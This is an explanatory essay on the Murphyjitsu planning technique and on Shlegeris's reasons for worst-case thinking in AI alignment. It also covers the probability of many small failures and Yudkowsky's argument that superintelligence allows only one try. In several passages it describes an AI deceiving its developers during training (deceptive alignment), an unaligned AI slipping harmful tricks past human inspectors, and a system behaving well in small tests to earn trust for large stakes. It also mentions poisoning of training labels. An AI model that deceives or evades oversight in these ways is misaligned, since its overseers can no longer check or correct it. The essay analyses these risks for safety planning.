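# Murphyjitsu in safety planning: finding and removing unlikely ways to fail

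## What the practice is, and how it differs from other worst-case arguments

Murphyjitsu is a technique for strengthening plans. The planner imagines that the plan has already failed, asks what went wrong, guards against that, and repeats the exercise until a failure would shock them. The name is a pun on Murphy's law (anything that can go wrong will go wrong) and jujitsu. The technique comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning and planning.

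In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris used the name Murphyjitsu for an argument about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. In his example, a terrorist joins the people labelling the training data for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of the mental work people do, and poisons the data with bad examples so that the system learns something harmful. Shlegeris does not think this is a very likely route to catastrophe, but he thinks there are probably 100 scenarios as plausible as this one, all fairly bad, and that it is worth some people's time to eliminate them.

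Shlegeris makes the argument in four sentences. He claims that some problems involve many odd things that could go wrong, and that a good outcome needs every one of them to go right. Each of those odd things is a mechanism of failure, a specific chain of events by which a plan or a system could end badly. He doesn't estimate how likely any of the 100 scenarios is, or how many people should work on them. He agrees that terrorists will probably never infiltrate a labelling team, so a listener who raises that point isn't disputing his argument.

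### The planner's version

CFAR describes the original procedure in a chapter of its handbook, *Murphyjitsu*. The procedure relies on what CFAR calls the inner simulator, a metaphor for the part of the mind that builds up a sense of how things usually go. People use it when they catch a falling pen, or when they can tell a friend is upset from the way he walks into the room. It usually produces a feeling or a vivid expectation rather than an argument, and Murphyjitsu uses one of those feelings, surprise, as a gauge.

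In step 0 the planner chooses a goal, such as applying to a particular school next autumn. In step 1 the planner outlines the plan in enough detail to picture each part: update the CV, read up on the application process, list people who might write a recommendation, and put a date on each. CFAR also asks for a "next action", the small first step, which here is to spend half an hour on the school's website.

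Step 2 is the surprise check. The planner imagines learning, months from now, that the application never went in, and rates how surprising that would be, from "sounds right" to complete bafflement. Anyone who gets home tired after a long commute would not be surprised at all. Step 3, which CFAR calls pre-hindsight, is to assume the failure happened and find a believable explanation, considering the planner's own habits as well as outside events. In this case, the planner most likely forgot about the website on a weekday evening. Step 4 is to find a single action that would prevent this, such as setting a phone alarm. This is a safeguard, meaning anything done to make a mechanism less likely or less harmful.

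In step 5, the planner repeats the surprise check with the improved plan. CFAR's school example ends with the alarm, but it is easy to continue. Suppose the planner imagines that the alarm rang and they filled in the form, but the application still failed because a professor forgot to send a promised letter. The planner now asks a second professor and makes a note to remind both. In the next round, the planner imagines the upload page crashing an hour before the deadline, so they move their private deadline three days earlier. The planner stops when they imagine hearing that the plan failed again and have no idea what could have happened.

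The last part of each round, doing something about the predicted failure, is easy to leave out. The blogger alkjash gives an example in *Day 10*, part of a month-long series of exercises. Two weeks before some fellowship essays were due, alkjash could predict exactly how they would get done. Alkjash would leave them untouched until two days before the deadline, be distracted by them during every attempt at research, and then edit them for ten minutes. Asked what followed from this, alkjash shrugged. A friend laughed, and alkjash then did the ten minutes of editing at once and submitted the essays, which left the two weeks free for research.

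CFAR acknowledges limits to how far a planner can trust the feeling of surprise. People get confident answers from the inner simulator whether or not they have relevant experience. For example, many drivers brake hard the first time they skid on ice because braking has always stopped the car before, but on ice it makes the skid worse. Vague questions also produce useless answers, so the plan has to be concrete. The inner simulator also handles large numbers badly. In CFAR's example, people offer the same donation to save 8,000 birds from an oil spill as to save 800,000.

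There is little evidence for the technique as a whole, as CFAR acknowledges. There is some academic support for individual steps, including pre-hindsight. This step is close to the premortem, a group exercise by the psychologist Gary Klein in which a team assumes that its project has failed and lists the reasons. For the complete procedure, CFAR claims strong anecdotal support "but no formal research", and says that it developed the technique by trying it out and collecting criticism. The chapter is nevertheless labelled "Epistemic status: Firm". Some readers of *Day 10* estimated the benefit. One reckoned that a single round makes a plan about 1.2 times as likely to succeed, and another that a few minutes' work on routine problems often adds 10 to 20 per cent. These estimates are impressions of the readers' own projects, without a comparison to plans made in other ways.

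### What changed in the borrowing

Alkjash's four-step version tells a planner who would not yet be shocked by failure to "simulate the most likely failure mode", defend against it and repeat. Alignment Forum's *Murphyjitsu*, a short reference entry on a website for alignment research, quotes those four steps as its definition. CFAR's wording is a little looser, but its planner also deals with whatever failure comes to mind first. So the everyday planner starts with the main risk, the one or few mechanisms that account for most of the probability of failure, then works down to less likely ones and stops when everything left seems far-fetched.

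Shlegeris's safety planner continues past that point. Nearly everyone, including Shlegeris, would be surprised to learn that a terrorist had poisoned the labels, so CFAR's rule would let the planner stop. He wants someone to continue because a hundred such mechanisms, each surprising on its own, may together make up an unsurprising risk. The borrowed practice therefore still involves imagining failures and guarding against them, but it must drop the surprise check as its test for stopping, or at least not rely on it alone.

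Two further reasons to distrust the check here follow from CFAR's own warnings. Nobody has lived through the building of an AGI, so people judging whether a failure would be surprising are like the driver on ice. And if people hardly feel the difference between 8,000 birds and 800,000, they may not feel the difference between a plan with three small holes and one with a hundred. The second point is an inference, since CFAR does not discuss plans with many small holes, but it suggests that a safety planner needs to write the mechanisms down and count them.

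Using Murphyjitsu in safety planning also changes who does the work. CFAR's planner is usually one person improving their own plan, who can address the main risk first and the rest later. Shlegeris is talking about a whole field. He claims that the unlikely mechanisms deserve *some* people's time, so most people could still work on the main risk. He doesn't suggest that the terrorist matters more than, say, a system that turns out to have harmful goals.

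### Five other reasons for assuming the worst

Shlegeris wrote his post because he thought people in AI safety had several different reasons for assuming the worst case and kept mixing them up. Murphyjitsu is one of the six reasons he lists. The others involve different claims about probability, and people who rely on them should respond differently to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

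In the first case, an adversary is working against the plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives the arithmetic in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input can receive about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, a random input causes trouble with a probability of about 10⁻²³⁰⁰, and a computer that tried a billion random inputs a second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe. An intelligent attacker who understands the program may still find one.

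Shlegeris applies this to a case where ten clever people inspect an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden tricks. He expects the AI to come up with something they miss. In this argument, the failure is rare among possible actions but still likely to happen. Someone making the argument should therefore grant that the action would be weird, and add that a powerful process is selecting for weird actions of that kind. A sceptic then has to show that no such selection is happening, that harmful actions don't exist, or that they are too hard to find.

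A patch (a safeguard against one mechanism only) achieves little against an adversary. Shlegeris says that a developer who removes only some of an unaligned AI's strategies has hardly made progress. MIRI's dialogue has an example from computer security. A programmer worried about stolen passwords encrypts the password file and hides the key somewhere else on the disk. Using seven keys in seven places would add little protection, because an attacker who has found the first two has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and will get the other five as well. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that the computer can check a login against but cannot turn back into the password. This design doesn't depend on keeping the file secret, though Yudkowsky would still protect the file as a second line of defence.

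Failure can also be likely when nobody is aiming at it, because most of the options are bad. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) studies trained models that themselves search for ways to reach some goal. Shlegeris cites its claim that there are more paths to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training for the sake of a different goal, than to robust alignment. Stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network step by step during training, does not search for harmful models, but it will probably arrive at one if most of the models it can reach are harmful. Shlegeris says that if half of them were sound, the chance of survival would be 50 per cent.

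Somebody who argues this way should answer "that is far-fetched" by saying that the situation probably is about this bad, and then discuss with the objector what the distribution of options looks like. The practical difference from the adversary case is that the risk in training depends on how common dangerous models are, while an adversary may need only one opening. Shlegeris admits that he had been getting this wrong until the day before he wrote the post. One of his readers added an intermediate case, in which developers keep making training runs and each run has a tiny chance of producing a model that could seize control. One of the runs will eventually produce such a model, although nobody was looking for it.

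Cryptographers assume the worst without predicting it. The inventors of public-key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message between them. They did not believe that somebody was always listening, but the assumption was simple to work with, and a method that works under it also works in every milder situation. Shlegeris says that alignment researchers who design certain training schemes assume they will have no tools for seeing inside a model. They expect such tools to exist, but want an alternative to relying on them. The right reply to the objection that such an assumption is far-fetched is to agree and carry on, since a solution to the hard case is likely to hold whatever the facts turn out to be.

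Shlegeris limits this view to people who are not yet convinced that the pessimistic assumption makes the problem impossible. Some readers thought that it often does. One, who wrote a doctoral thesis on such assumptions, expected most of them to make alignment unsolvable and put more hope in lessons from existing systems. Another replied that whether the problem is solvable depends on what we demand of the system. In this reader's view, accurate predictions are unattainable in the worst case, but it may still be reasonable to demand that a robot not deliberately murder its owner.

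Another argument, from marginal effort, starts from uncertainty about how hard alignment is. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success, *p*, follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve that depends on the gap between the progress made and the difficulty of the problem. A small amount of extra progress then raises *p* in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). That product is 0.25 when the chances are even and about 0.01 when *p* is 1 or 99 per cent, so the same work adds roughly 25 times as much to the chance of success at even odds as at either extreme.

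Yudkowsky makes the point with odds in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a sequel to his earlier dialogue. A careless project faces odds of 1,000,000 to 1 against building a secure system. Good advice improves those odds fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success still rounds to 0.0 per cent. The same fivefold improvement would raise a 15 per cent chance of success to about 47 per cent.

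On this view, people who put the probability of catastrophe well below one half have a reason to work on worlds that are worse than they expect, while people who put it above one half should prepare for worlds that are better than they expect. Neither group claims that the worlds it works on are the likely ones. If critics call a worse-than-expected scenario far-fetched, the people working on it should agree that it is surprisingly bad and reply that they can make the biggest difference there. A reader of the post objected that the mathematics does not single out 50 per cent as the place to work, because if everyone else is already working on the evenly balanced worlds, a newcomer may do more good in a neglected one.

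The remaining reason is that people plan too optimistically, which is known as the planning fallacy. Shlegeris gives it one sentence and credits it to Ryan Greenblatt, who had commented on a draft. In a classic experiment reported by CFAR, researchers asked 37 psychology students how long their final theses would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The average answer was 48.6 days, but the theses took 55.5 days on average, about 14 per cent longer. The claim is that planners underestimate how likely their plans are to fail. It applies to plans in general and does not identify any particular mechanism. Shlegeris doesn't say how to answer "that is far-fetched" in this case. A consistent answer would be that plans like this one have often seemed safe to the people who made them, and that the record of such plans is a better guide than that impression.

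For Murphyjitsu, he cheerfully concedes that the scenario probably will not come up, but replies that it still seems a good idea to "crush all these low-probability mechanisms".

### Two questions, and what readers made of the post

Mary Phuong, who also commented on the draft, proposed sorting the arguments by whether they address when to believe that things will go badly or when to focus on the worlds where they do. The arguments from the adversary, the preponderance of bad options and the planning fallacy are about belief, so anyone who accepts them should raise their estimate of the chance of failure. The cryptographer's argument and the argument from marginal effort are about where to work and don't affect that estimate.

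Murphyjitsu mostly belongs with the arguments about where to work, since Shlegeris does not expect any particular one of his hundred scenarios to happen. Its defenders must still believe, at least, that the scenarios together pose enough risk to justify assigning people to them.

Readers disagreed about how much Shlegeris's post achieved. One wrote that it had revealed a confusion they hadn't known they had and given them a good framework for resolving it. Another called it "relatively banal" and complained that its list had no connecting thread, left the logistic curve unexplained, and seemed to include the planning fallacy as an afterthought. This critic also said that the section on differences between the arguments only gives things to say when challenged and doesn't explain what makes the arguments different.

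That last complaint is partly fair, because a stock reply is a sign of a problem. But the post also describes a deeper difference where it contrasts training with an adversary. The difference is in what happens to the risk when someone removes one mechanism and leaves the others in place.

### Which argument is it?

Four questions, taken in order, will usually identify the argument behind a worrying scenario.

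1. Is some person or process searching for this failure? If so, the argument is about an adversary, and closing one route may leave the risk almost where it was.
2. If nothing is searching for it, does the speaker think it likely anyway? Then the claim is that most of the options are bad, or that people's estimates run low, and the discussion should turn to the evidence for that.
3. If the speaker thinks it unlikely, would they still want a solution after learning that the problem will certainly not arise this time? A cryptographer would, for the sake of a method that works everywhere.
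4. If they would drop it, why did they pick it? Perhaps their work shifts the odds most in a world that bad, which is the argument from marginal effort. If it is simply one of many small mechanisms that somebody could take off the list, the argument is Murphyjitsu, and removing the mechanism lowers the risk by roughly that mechanism's own share.

The terrorist among the labellers is a mixed case, which the first question alone does not settle. The scenario is improbable because it requires a terrorist to be on the team, and Shlegeris treats that as one unlikely event among many. But once the planner supposes that the terrorist is there, the terrorist has to be treated as an adversary, who will respond to a check for one kind of bad label by using another.

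A reader of the post pointed out that much likelier culprits could do the same damage, such as a disgruntled employee, a criminal group, a software bug or an intern who makes a mistake. The reader added, without naming cases, that all of these had already corrupted data in important software projects. If that is even partly true, Shlegeris chose an unlikely example of a fairly likely kind of failure, and screening the staff for terrorists would be a poor use of effort. A barrier, meaning a safeguard that works against many mechanisms at once, would be better. For instance, two people could label each item separately and a third could look into the disagreements, which would catch many of the bad labels regardless of who or what had produced them.

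The ten people inspecting an unaligned AI's proposals are in a different position. Suppose they think of 100 tricks and find a way to block 50. If the tricks were equally likely accidents, this would halve the risk. But an AI that is looking for a way through and can find the other 50 needs only one, so the risk is hardly lower. Whether training produces such an AI is a separate question. For that, Shlegeris would ask how common such models are, and a training change that made them half as common would cut the risk by about half.

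## Why guard against a problem that probably will not come up

The case for guarding against a terrorist among the labellers also depends on the other 99 scenarios in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 100 scenarios has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

If a project has a hundred possible failure mechanisms, each with a probability of 0.001, and the occurrence of one does not change the chance of any other, the project avoids them all with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905. The chance that at least one occurs is about 9.5 per cent. Removing fifty of them lowers this to about 4.9 per cent.

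Learning that at least one failure mechanism on the list had occurred would be about as surprising as correctly guessing the last digit of a stranger's phone number on the first try.

### When the mechanisms overlap

Assuming that the mechanisms are independent makes the calculation easy, but the assumption is probably false. A developer who is careless about screening staff may well be careless about checking data too. Without the assumption, the chance of at least one failure could be anywhere from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent. It would be 0.1 per cent, the largest single probability, if all hundred mechanisms occurred in exactly the same circumstances, and 10 per cent, the sum of the probabilities, if no two ever occurred together. The independent case is near the top of this range because two independent events with a chance of 0.1 per cent each rarely coincide.

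A common cause, one fault that sets off several mechanisms, puts the total chance of failure in between. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the developer rushes the project. In a rush, each of the 100 mechanisms has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a failure, and without a rush none of them can. Each mechanism still has an overall chance of 0.1 per cent, but the total is now 10 per cent of (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 6.3 per cent. If a rush instead has a 1 per cent chance of happening and gives each mechanism a 10 per cent chance of causing a failure, the total falls to about 1 per cent.

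Patches also remove less risk when mechanisms overlap. In the milder version of the rush, removing fifty mechanisms lowers the total from 6.3 to about 4 per cent, so less than half the risk is removed. In the severe version it hardly lowers the total, because the remaining fifty will almost certainly produce a failure if the rush happens. Preventing the rush would remove the whole risk in both versions. A planner can therefore expect a patch to remove roughly its mechanism's share of the risk only where mechanisms seldom coincide.

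Backups are different because a disaster may require all of them to fail at once. The Conversation's *What is acceptable risk when planning a nuclear power plant* describes the reactors at Fukushima, which could draw power for cooling from the plant itself, the grid, emergency generators or batteries. If four such systems each failed one time in a hundred, independently, all four would fail together one time in 100 million. But the electrical and emergency equipment was in the basement, where a single flood could disable it. Overlap between failures makes a disaster more likely than the independent calculation suggests when every safeguard has to fail, although it makes the total risk smaller than the sum of the separate risks when any one failure is enough.

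### What the main risk does to the gain

Most projects also face a main risk. For an AGI project, it might be that the system turns out to have harmful goals. The table shows how much a planner gains by removing all 100 small mechanisms at different levels of main risk, assuming that the main risk and the small mechanisms are all independent.

| Main risk | Total risk with the small mechanisms | Total risk without them | Gain in percentage points |
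|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5% | 0% | 9.5 |
| 20% | 27.6% | 20% | 7.6 |
| 50% | 54.8% | 50% | 4.8 |
| 90% | 90.95% | 90% | 0.95 |

The gain shrinks because removing a small risk helps only if the rest of the project goes well. If the system has harmful goals and causes a catastrophe, preventing someone from poisoning the labels won't have helped. With a main risk of *m* and a combined small risk of *s*, the gain is (1 − *m*) × *s*. If the main risk is 20 per cent, there is an 80 per cent chance of avoiding it, so removing a combined small risk of 9.5 per cent gains 80 per cent of 9.5, or 7.6 percentage points.

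Removing the small mechanisms multiplies the chance of success by about 1.105 in every row, whether that takes it from 72.4 to 80 per cent or from 9.05 to 10 per cent. A pessimist and an optimist can therefore agree on the proportional gain and still disagree about whether the work is worth doing.

Murphyjitsu removes failures that are separate from the main risk, so it is worth most when that risk is lowest. This differs from the argument from marginal effort, in which extra progress on the difficulty that decides the whole outcome is worth most when the odds are even. People who think alignment will probably go well therefore have the strongest reason to clear away odd scenarios, though they may also be the most inclined to find those scenarios silly.

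The main risk can overlap with the small ones as well. If the small mechanisms occur only in projects that the main risk would have ruined anyway, removing them gains nothing. If they occur only in the other projects, removing them gains the full 9.5 points, as long as the main risk would ruin no more than 90.5% of projects. A planner should therefore ask whether the conditions that would let a terrorist onto the team would also let a badly trained system through. Even where removing the small risks helps, the same effort might do more against the main risk, depending on how much work each takes.

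### Parfit's case for counting small chances

In *Reasons and Persons*, in a chapter called "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) says it is a mistake to ignore very small chances when they would affect very many people or when people would take them very many times. A critic might make this mistake by accepting the sums but still thinking that sensible people do not plan around chances of one in a thousand, let alone one in a million.

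Parfit begins with voting. He uses an estimate that one vote in a large, closely balanced American state has about one chance in 100 million of deciding a presidential election. He then supposes that there are 200 million Americans and that one candidate would be better for them on average. Multiplying the average benefit per person by 200 million and dividing by 100 million gives twice the average benefit. Subtracting the burden of going to vote gives the expected benefit of voting. Because the large number of people roughly offsets the small chance, the vote is worth casting if the better candidate would bring the average American a benefit greater than half that burden.

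Parfit had made this argument three years earlier in *Correspondence* (1981), a short letter to a philosophy journal replying to two essays on why utilitarians should ignore very tiny chances. He accepts that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but denies that a nuclear engineer would be irrational to think about the same chance of killing a million people. He adds that if most of us are wrong about this, somebody needs to show it.

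The book adds a second argument, and Murphyjitsu depends on this one. Suppose the engineers ignored every chance at or below one in a million, and each of a reactor's many components had a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing in a way that caused a catastrophe. Parfit says that with many reactors, it would not take many days before people had run the risk a million times. For example, with 100 reactors that each had 1,000 such components, people would run it a million times in ten days, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be about 63 per cent.

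Unlike Parfit's components, Shlegeris's hundred scenarios differ from one another, but this doesn't affect the sum. The probability estimates for his scenarios are less reliable, because an engineer can test a thousand valves but nobody has checked a thousand labelling teams for terrorists. Parfit's argument implies that a planner should count each chance at its true size, but it doesn't show how to find that size.

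In *A Small Chance of Disaster*, the philosopher John Broome argues that the option most likely to turn out best may still be the wrong choice if it also creates a small chance of a great disaster. His example is climate change, where some writers think the small chance of disaster matters more than what is expected to happen. Whether they are right depends on a moral judgement about how bad the disaster would be.

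### Treating small chances as zero

Some philosophers think planners should ignore small probabilities, as Parfit's careless engineers did, at least below a threshold much lower than the engineers'. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. According to Wikipedia's article *Nicolausian discounting*, Monton named the view after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who wrote in 1714 that people must neglect cases of very small probability.

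Bernoulli was trying to solve the St Petersburg paradox. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize starts at two dollars and doubles with every tail. The probability of winning two dollars is one half, four dollars a quarter, and so on, so each possible prize adds one dollar to the expected payoff. There are infinitely many possible prizes, so the expected payoff is infinite, and someone who cared only about expected payoff would give up all their savings to play. Three times out of four, they would win four dollars or less. Monton also discusses Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward. However little you believe the stranger, the promised reward can be large enough to outweigh your doubts. Monton says a person who maximises expected utility in cases like these will probably end up poor, and needlessly so.

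Outside gambling, a threshold below which chances count as zero helps moral theories with absolute prohibitions, as Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory*. If a theory forbids killing an innocent person and every car journey carries some chance of doing so, the theory seems to forbid driving. With such a threshold, it can permit driving when the chance is small enough.

The problem with ignoring risks below a threshold is that a scenario's probability depends on how narrowly it is described. If the threshold is one in 10,000, the terrorist scenario counts, at one in 1,000. But a terrorist might join any of ten labelling teams, in any of ten months, and poison the data in any of ten ways. If those thousand versions are equally likely, each has a probability of one in a million, and a planner who applies the threshold to each version can ignore them all, though the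 total risk is still one in 1,000. By dividing finely enough, a planner could justify ignoring any danger, even one with a probability of 90 per cent.

The partition problem is most serious for a planner who works from a list, because Murphyjitsu deliberately breaks a vague danger into specific chains of events, each less likely than the danger as a whole. If planners could ignore unlikely entries, a more careful planner would write a longer list and have an excuse to ignore more of it.

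A defender of thresholds can reply that the planner should group all equally bad outcomes before applying the threshold. That puts the thousand versions of the terrorist scenario back together, along with the other ninety-nine mechanisms if they all end in the same catastrophe. But real outcomes are seldom equally bad. One catastrophe might kill slightly more people than another, so the defender has to say how similar two outcomes must be to belong to the same group.

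Tail Discounting avoids that question. It ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed amount of probability at each end. With a threshold of 1 per cent, a planner facing the 9.5 per cent risk would disregard the worst 1 per cent and still count most of the catastrophes, however finely anyone had divided them. But if the total risk of catastrophe were 0.5 per cent, the planner would have to treat the project as perfectly safe, even if the catastrophe were human extinction.

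Pietro Cibinel (2023) thinks that no precise rule of this sort will work. Any such rule, he argues, either still lets tiny chances of enormous payoffs dominate some decisions, which the threshold was supposed to prevent, or produces circular preferences, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. He argues that letting the threshold vary from one situation to another does not help, because one of the two problems comes back.

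The partition problem is a good reason not to apply a threshold to each mechanism separately, but it doesn't show that a planner must attend to every risk, however small. A planner who believes in thresholds can apply one to the total risk, which at 9.5 per cent is far above any threshold people have reason to defend.

### When tiny chances take over

If no chance is too small to count, however, a large enough imagined harm can outweigh everything else. Philosophers call this position fanaticism, which Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines as the view that any chance, however small, of a sufficiently better outcome is preferable to a guaranteed good one. In Kosonen's example, fanaticism implies that people should give up a guaranteed Utopia for the slightest chance of a sufficiently good Mega Utopia.

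*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to avoid this. In its story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. He keeps offering trades, each multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks worthwhile. After 50,000 of them, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

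The devil's steps are the same size as the risks from the illustrative mechanisms, so the probability that the ticket works after 100 trades, 0.905, is also the chance of escaping all 100 mechanisms. A developer who accepts one more small danger for a much better product is making the same kind of trade, and may find each one reasonable.

Beckstead and Thomas use the story to present a choice between three unattractive positions. Under a timid theory, it is sometimes better to turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny drop in probability. Under a reckless theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, it is better to give up any certain good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a big enough gain. The third position is to accept every trade but deny that the last ticket is better than the first, which means rejecting the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than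 C, then A is better than C. Anyone who keeps that principle and isn't timid must be reckless, because they will accept each further trade, however small the chance becomes.

Treating small chances as zero is one form of timidity. If the threshold is one in a million, a chance slightly below it is ignored while one slightly above it counts in full, so a tiny change in probability that crosses the threshold can matter more than the size of any prize. Beckstead and Thomas list Nicholas Smith (2014) and Monton as advocates of this view. Another timid view is that value has an upper limit, so that after enough happy years, more of them add almost nothing. Under expected value theory, which ranks options by the sum of each outcome's value times its probability, a theory is reckless exactly when value has no such limit.

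The paradox also has a version for losses, which are what safety planners worry about. A negatively reckless person will accept many years of certain suffering to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently longer period of suffering. Planners who reasoned this way would have to guard against any danger that someone could describe as horrible enough, and would put all their resources into the most horrible one. Setting a limit on how bad an outcome can be would prevent this, but Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of such limits, because additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad.

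The worry about fanaticism applies less to Murphyjitsu than it might seem. The mechanisms on Shlegeris's list lead to roughly the same kind of catastrophe, so none of them ranks higher because it would do more harm. Suppose the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people and a safeguard costs as much as saving ten lives by other means. On expected lives alone, the safeguard is worth buying if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about one in 800 million. A reduction of one in a thousand is far more than enough. If the planner also counts the lives of all future generations, the required reduction is much smaller, and the worry applies again.

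Serious disagreement about whether to guard against a risk starts at probabilities far below one in a thousand. Gregory Lewis (2023), in "Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian", argues that worries about Pascal's Mugging are out of place for risks of one in a million or higher, though a probability like 10⁻⁶⁰ may need different treatment. The chance of a planet-killing asteroid hitting Earth is about one in a million to one in 10 million per century, and Lewis thinks most people are glad that somebody is addressing it.

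Lewis also notes that people can make a risk look large or small by choosing the period. By his rough figures, crossing a British road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury, while doing so every day for fifty years carries a risk of about one in seven. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use a similar example, which the blog post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* reports and disputes. Cyclists run about a one-in-a-million risk of death every 35 miles, and nobody calls them fanatical for wearing helmets. But most cyclists ride far more than 35 miles in a lifetime, so the example supports Parfit's point about repeated chances better than it supports acting on a one-off chance of one in a million.

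### Projects that allow only one try

The 9.5 per cent risk is more serious when nobody can try again. If a company can repeat a failed project, both attempts will fail less than 1 per cent of the time, even if the same 100 mechanisms remain in place and the company learns nothing from the first attempt. If the first failure rules out a second attempt, the risk of failure remains 9.5 per cent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argues that creating artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI vastly smarter than humanity, is a project of the second kind because a sufficiently severe mistake would kill everyone, though he does not claim that every mistake would. He argues that plans to correct errors later do not remove this danger, since an error may disable the means of correction, as one did on the Viking 1 lander.

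One of his examples is the Mars Observer, a NASA probe that cost $813 million. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days in space, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve had leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes and understood the physics very well, but no test on Earth could have reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity. A Murphyjitsu list is supposed to contain specific, unlikely-sounding chains of events like this one.

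Yudkowsky's other main example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. French commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the forests of the Ardennes, which would leave time to move troops there. The Germans got through faster, and France fell. France had only one chance at the war, even though its soldiers had many chances to win or lose individual fights. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a new shoe company, which can redesign a shoe many times but will usually get only one chance to survive as a business.

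Yudkowsky argues that AI developers can experiment safely only on systems that are unable to kill everyone, but must then apply what they learn to systems that could. A system that reasons well may recognise that difference and act on it. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion, since a dishonest borrower has good reason to repay the ten in order to get the billion.

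### How much can earlier failures teach?

Several AI safety researchers had answered this line of thought before the essay appeared, mostly in replies to a list of arguments that Yudkowsky published in June 2022. Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accused him of conflating the claim that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano expects people to learn a lot from experiments. Sam Marks said that talk of a first critical try downplays trial and error on non-critical tries, and added that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it. Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, pointed out that people can still learn from failures that are not existential.

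Defenders of the new essay replied that Yudkowsky had never said experiments teach nothing. His question is whether developers will learn enough. One defender compared the dispute to a painter who asks whether she will sell enough pictures this month to cover the rent, and is told only that selling pictures brings in money.

Marks then restated his position in the comments. He agrees that each level of AI capability carries some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe, but he thinks that chance depends heavily on what people do beforehand with weaker systems, such as researching alignment and control, making the world harder to attack, and getting weaker AIs to do useful safety work. How much this helps will depend on how much time there is, how well people use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks and another commenter both concluded that the disagreement is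 one of degree, and that the essay gives no one a reason to change their estimate. They seem right, because the Mars Observer and the Maginot Line show that careful preparation can fall short, but not how far it will fall short for AI.

Another reader comments that a "first critical try" is critical if failure would be unacceptable, and first to the extent that it differs from everything people have tested. Developers can therefore reduce the danger by running realistic tests, which make the eventual try less of a first, and by adding layers of monitoring and redundancy, which can make it less critical. The commenter expects several such tries as one generation of AI builds the next. If two independent tries each had a one-in-three chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 56 per cent.

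That comment also shows a tension between irretrievability and Murphyjitsu. The commenter puts the chance of failure on current plans at 80 or 90 per cent, mainly because of racing between companies, poor understanding of AI and the number of critical tries. If the main risk were that high, removing all 100 small mechanisms would lower the total risk by only one or two percentage points. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody wise would try to build a superintelligence with anything like current methods, and a list of patches would not change that. Irretrievability makes every failure worse, including the rare ones, but it gives people a strong reason to work through a list of rare failures only if they also believe that the main risk is moderate. That belief is closer to the position of the people Yudkowsky is arguing with.

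Optimism about learning from experience is less justified for rare mechanisms than for the main risk. If most systems develop harmful goals under some training method, developers will see it in weaker systems after a few attempts. A mechanism with a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in each trial would need about 700 trials to have an even chance of appearing. Developers can do better by creating the conditions on purpose, for example by paying someone to poison a batch of labels and seeing whether the checks catch it, but they can do this only for mechanisms they have already thought of.

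## How to find the unlikely mechanisms

A planner can remove a hundred small mechanisms only after someone has listed them. Asking the people on the project what could go wrong is the easiest way to start the list, but CFAR's *Murphyjitsu* chapter warns that this question often fails. It cites 37 psychology students whose theses took longer, on average, than their own worst-case forecasts.

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports that study, which supports CFAR less firmly than the two averages suggest. An interviewer telephoned the students in their final semester and asked for their best estimate of when they would finish, and for the dates they would expect if everything went as well or as badly as possible. The best estimates averaged 33.9 days, about three weeks less than the work actually took the 33 students who finished while the researchers were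 still keeping records. That gap is much too large to be chance, but the 6.9-day gap between the worst case and the outcome was not statistically significant, which CFAR does not mention. On the other hand, the averages leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters after the call, and only 18 of all 37 students met their worst-case date.

Asking for the worst case moved the average forecast about two weeks later without making it more accurate. The worst-case dates were off by an average of 23.2 days, early or late, and the best estimates by 22.6. The worst-case dates were also no better at predicting which students would finish early and which late. The students seem to have added a safety margin without learning anything new about their theses. But the interviewer asked only for dates, so we don't know what the students would have written if asked for causes.

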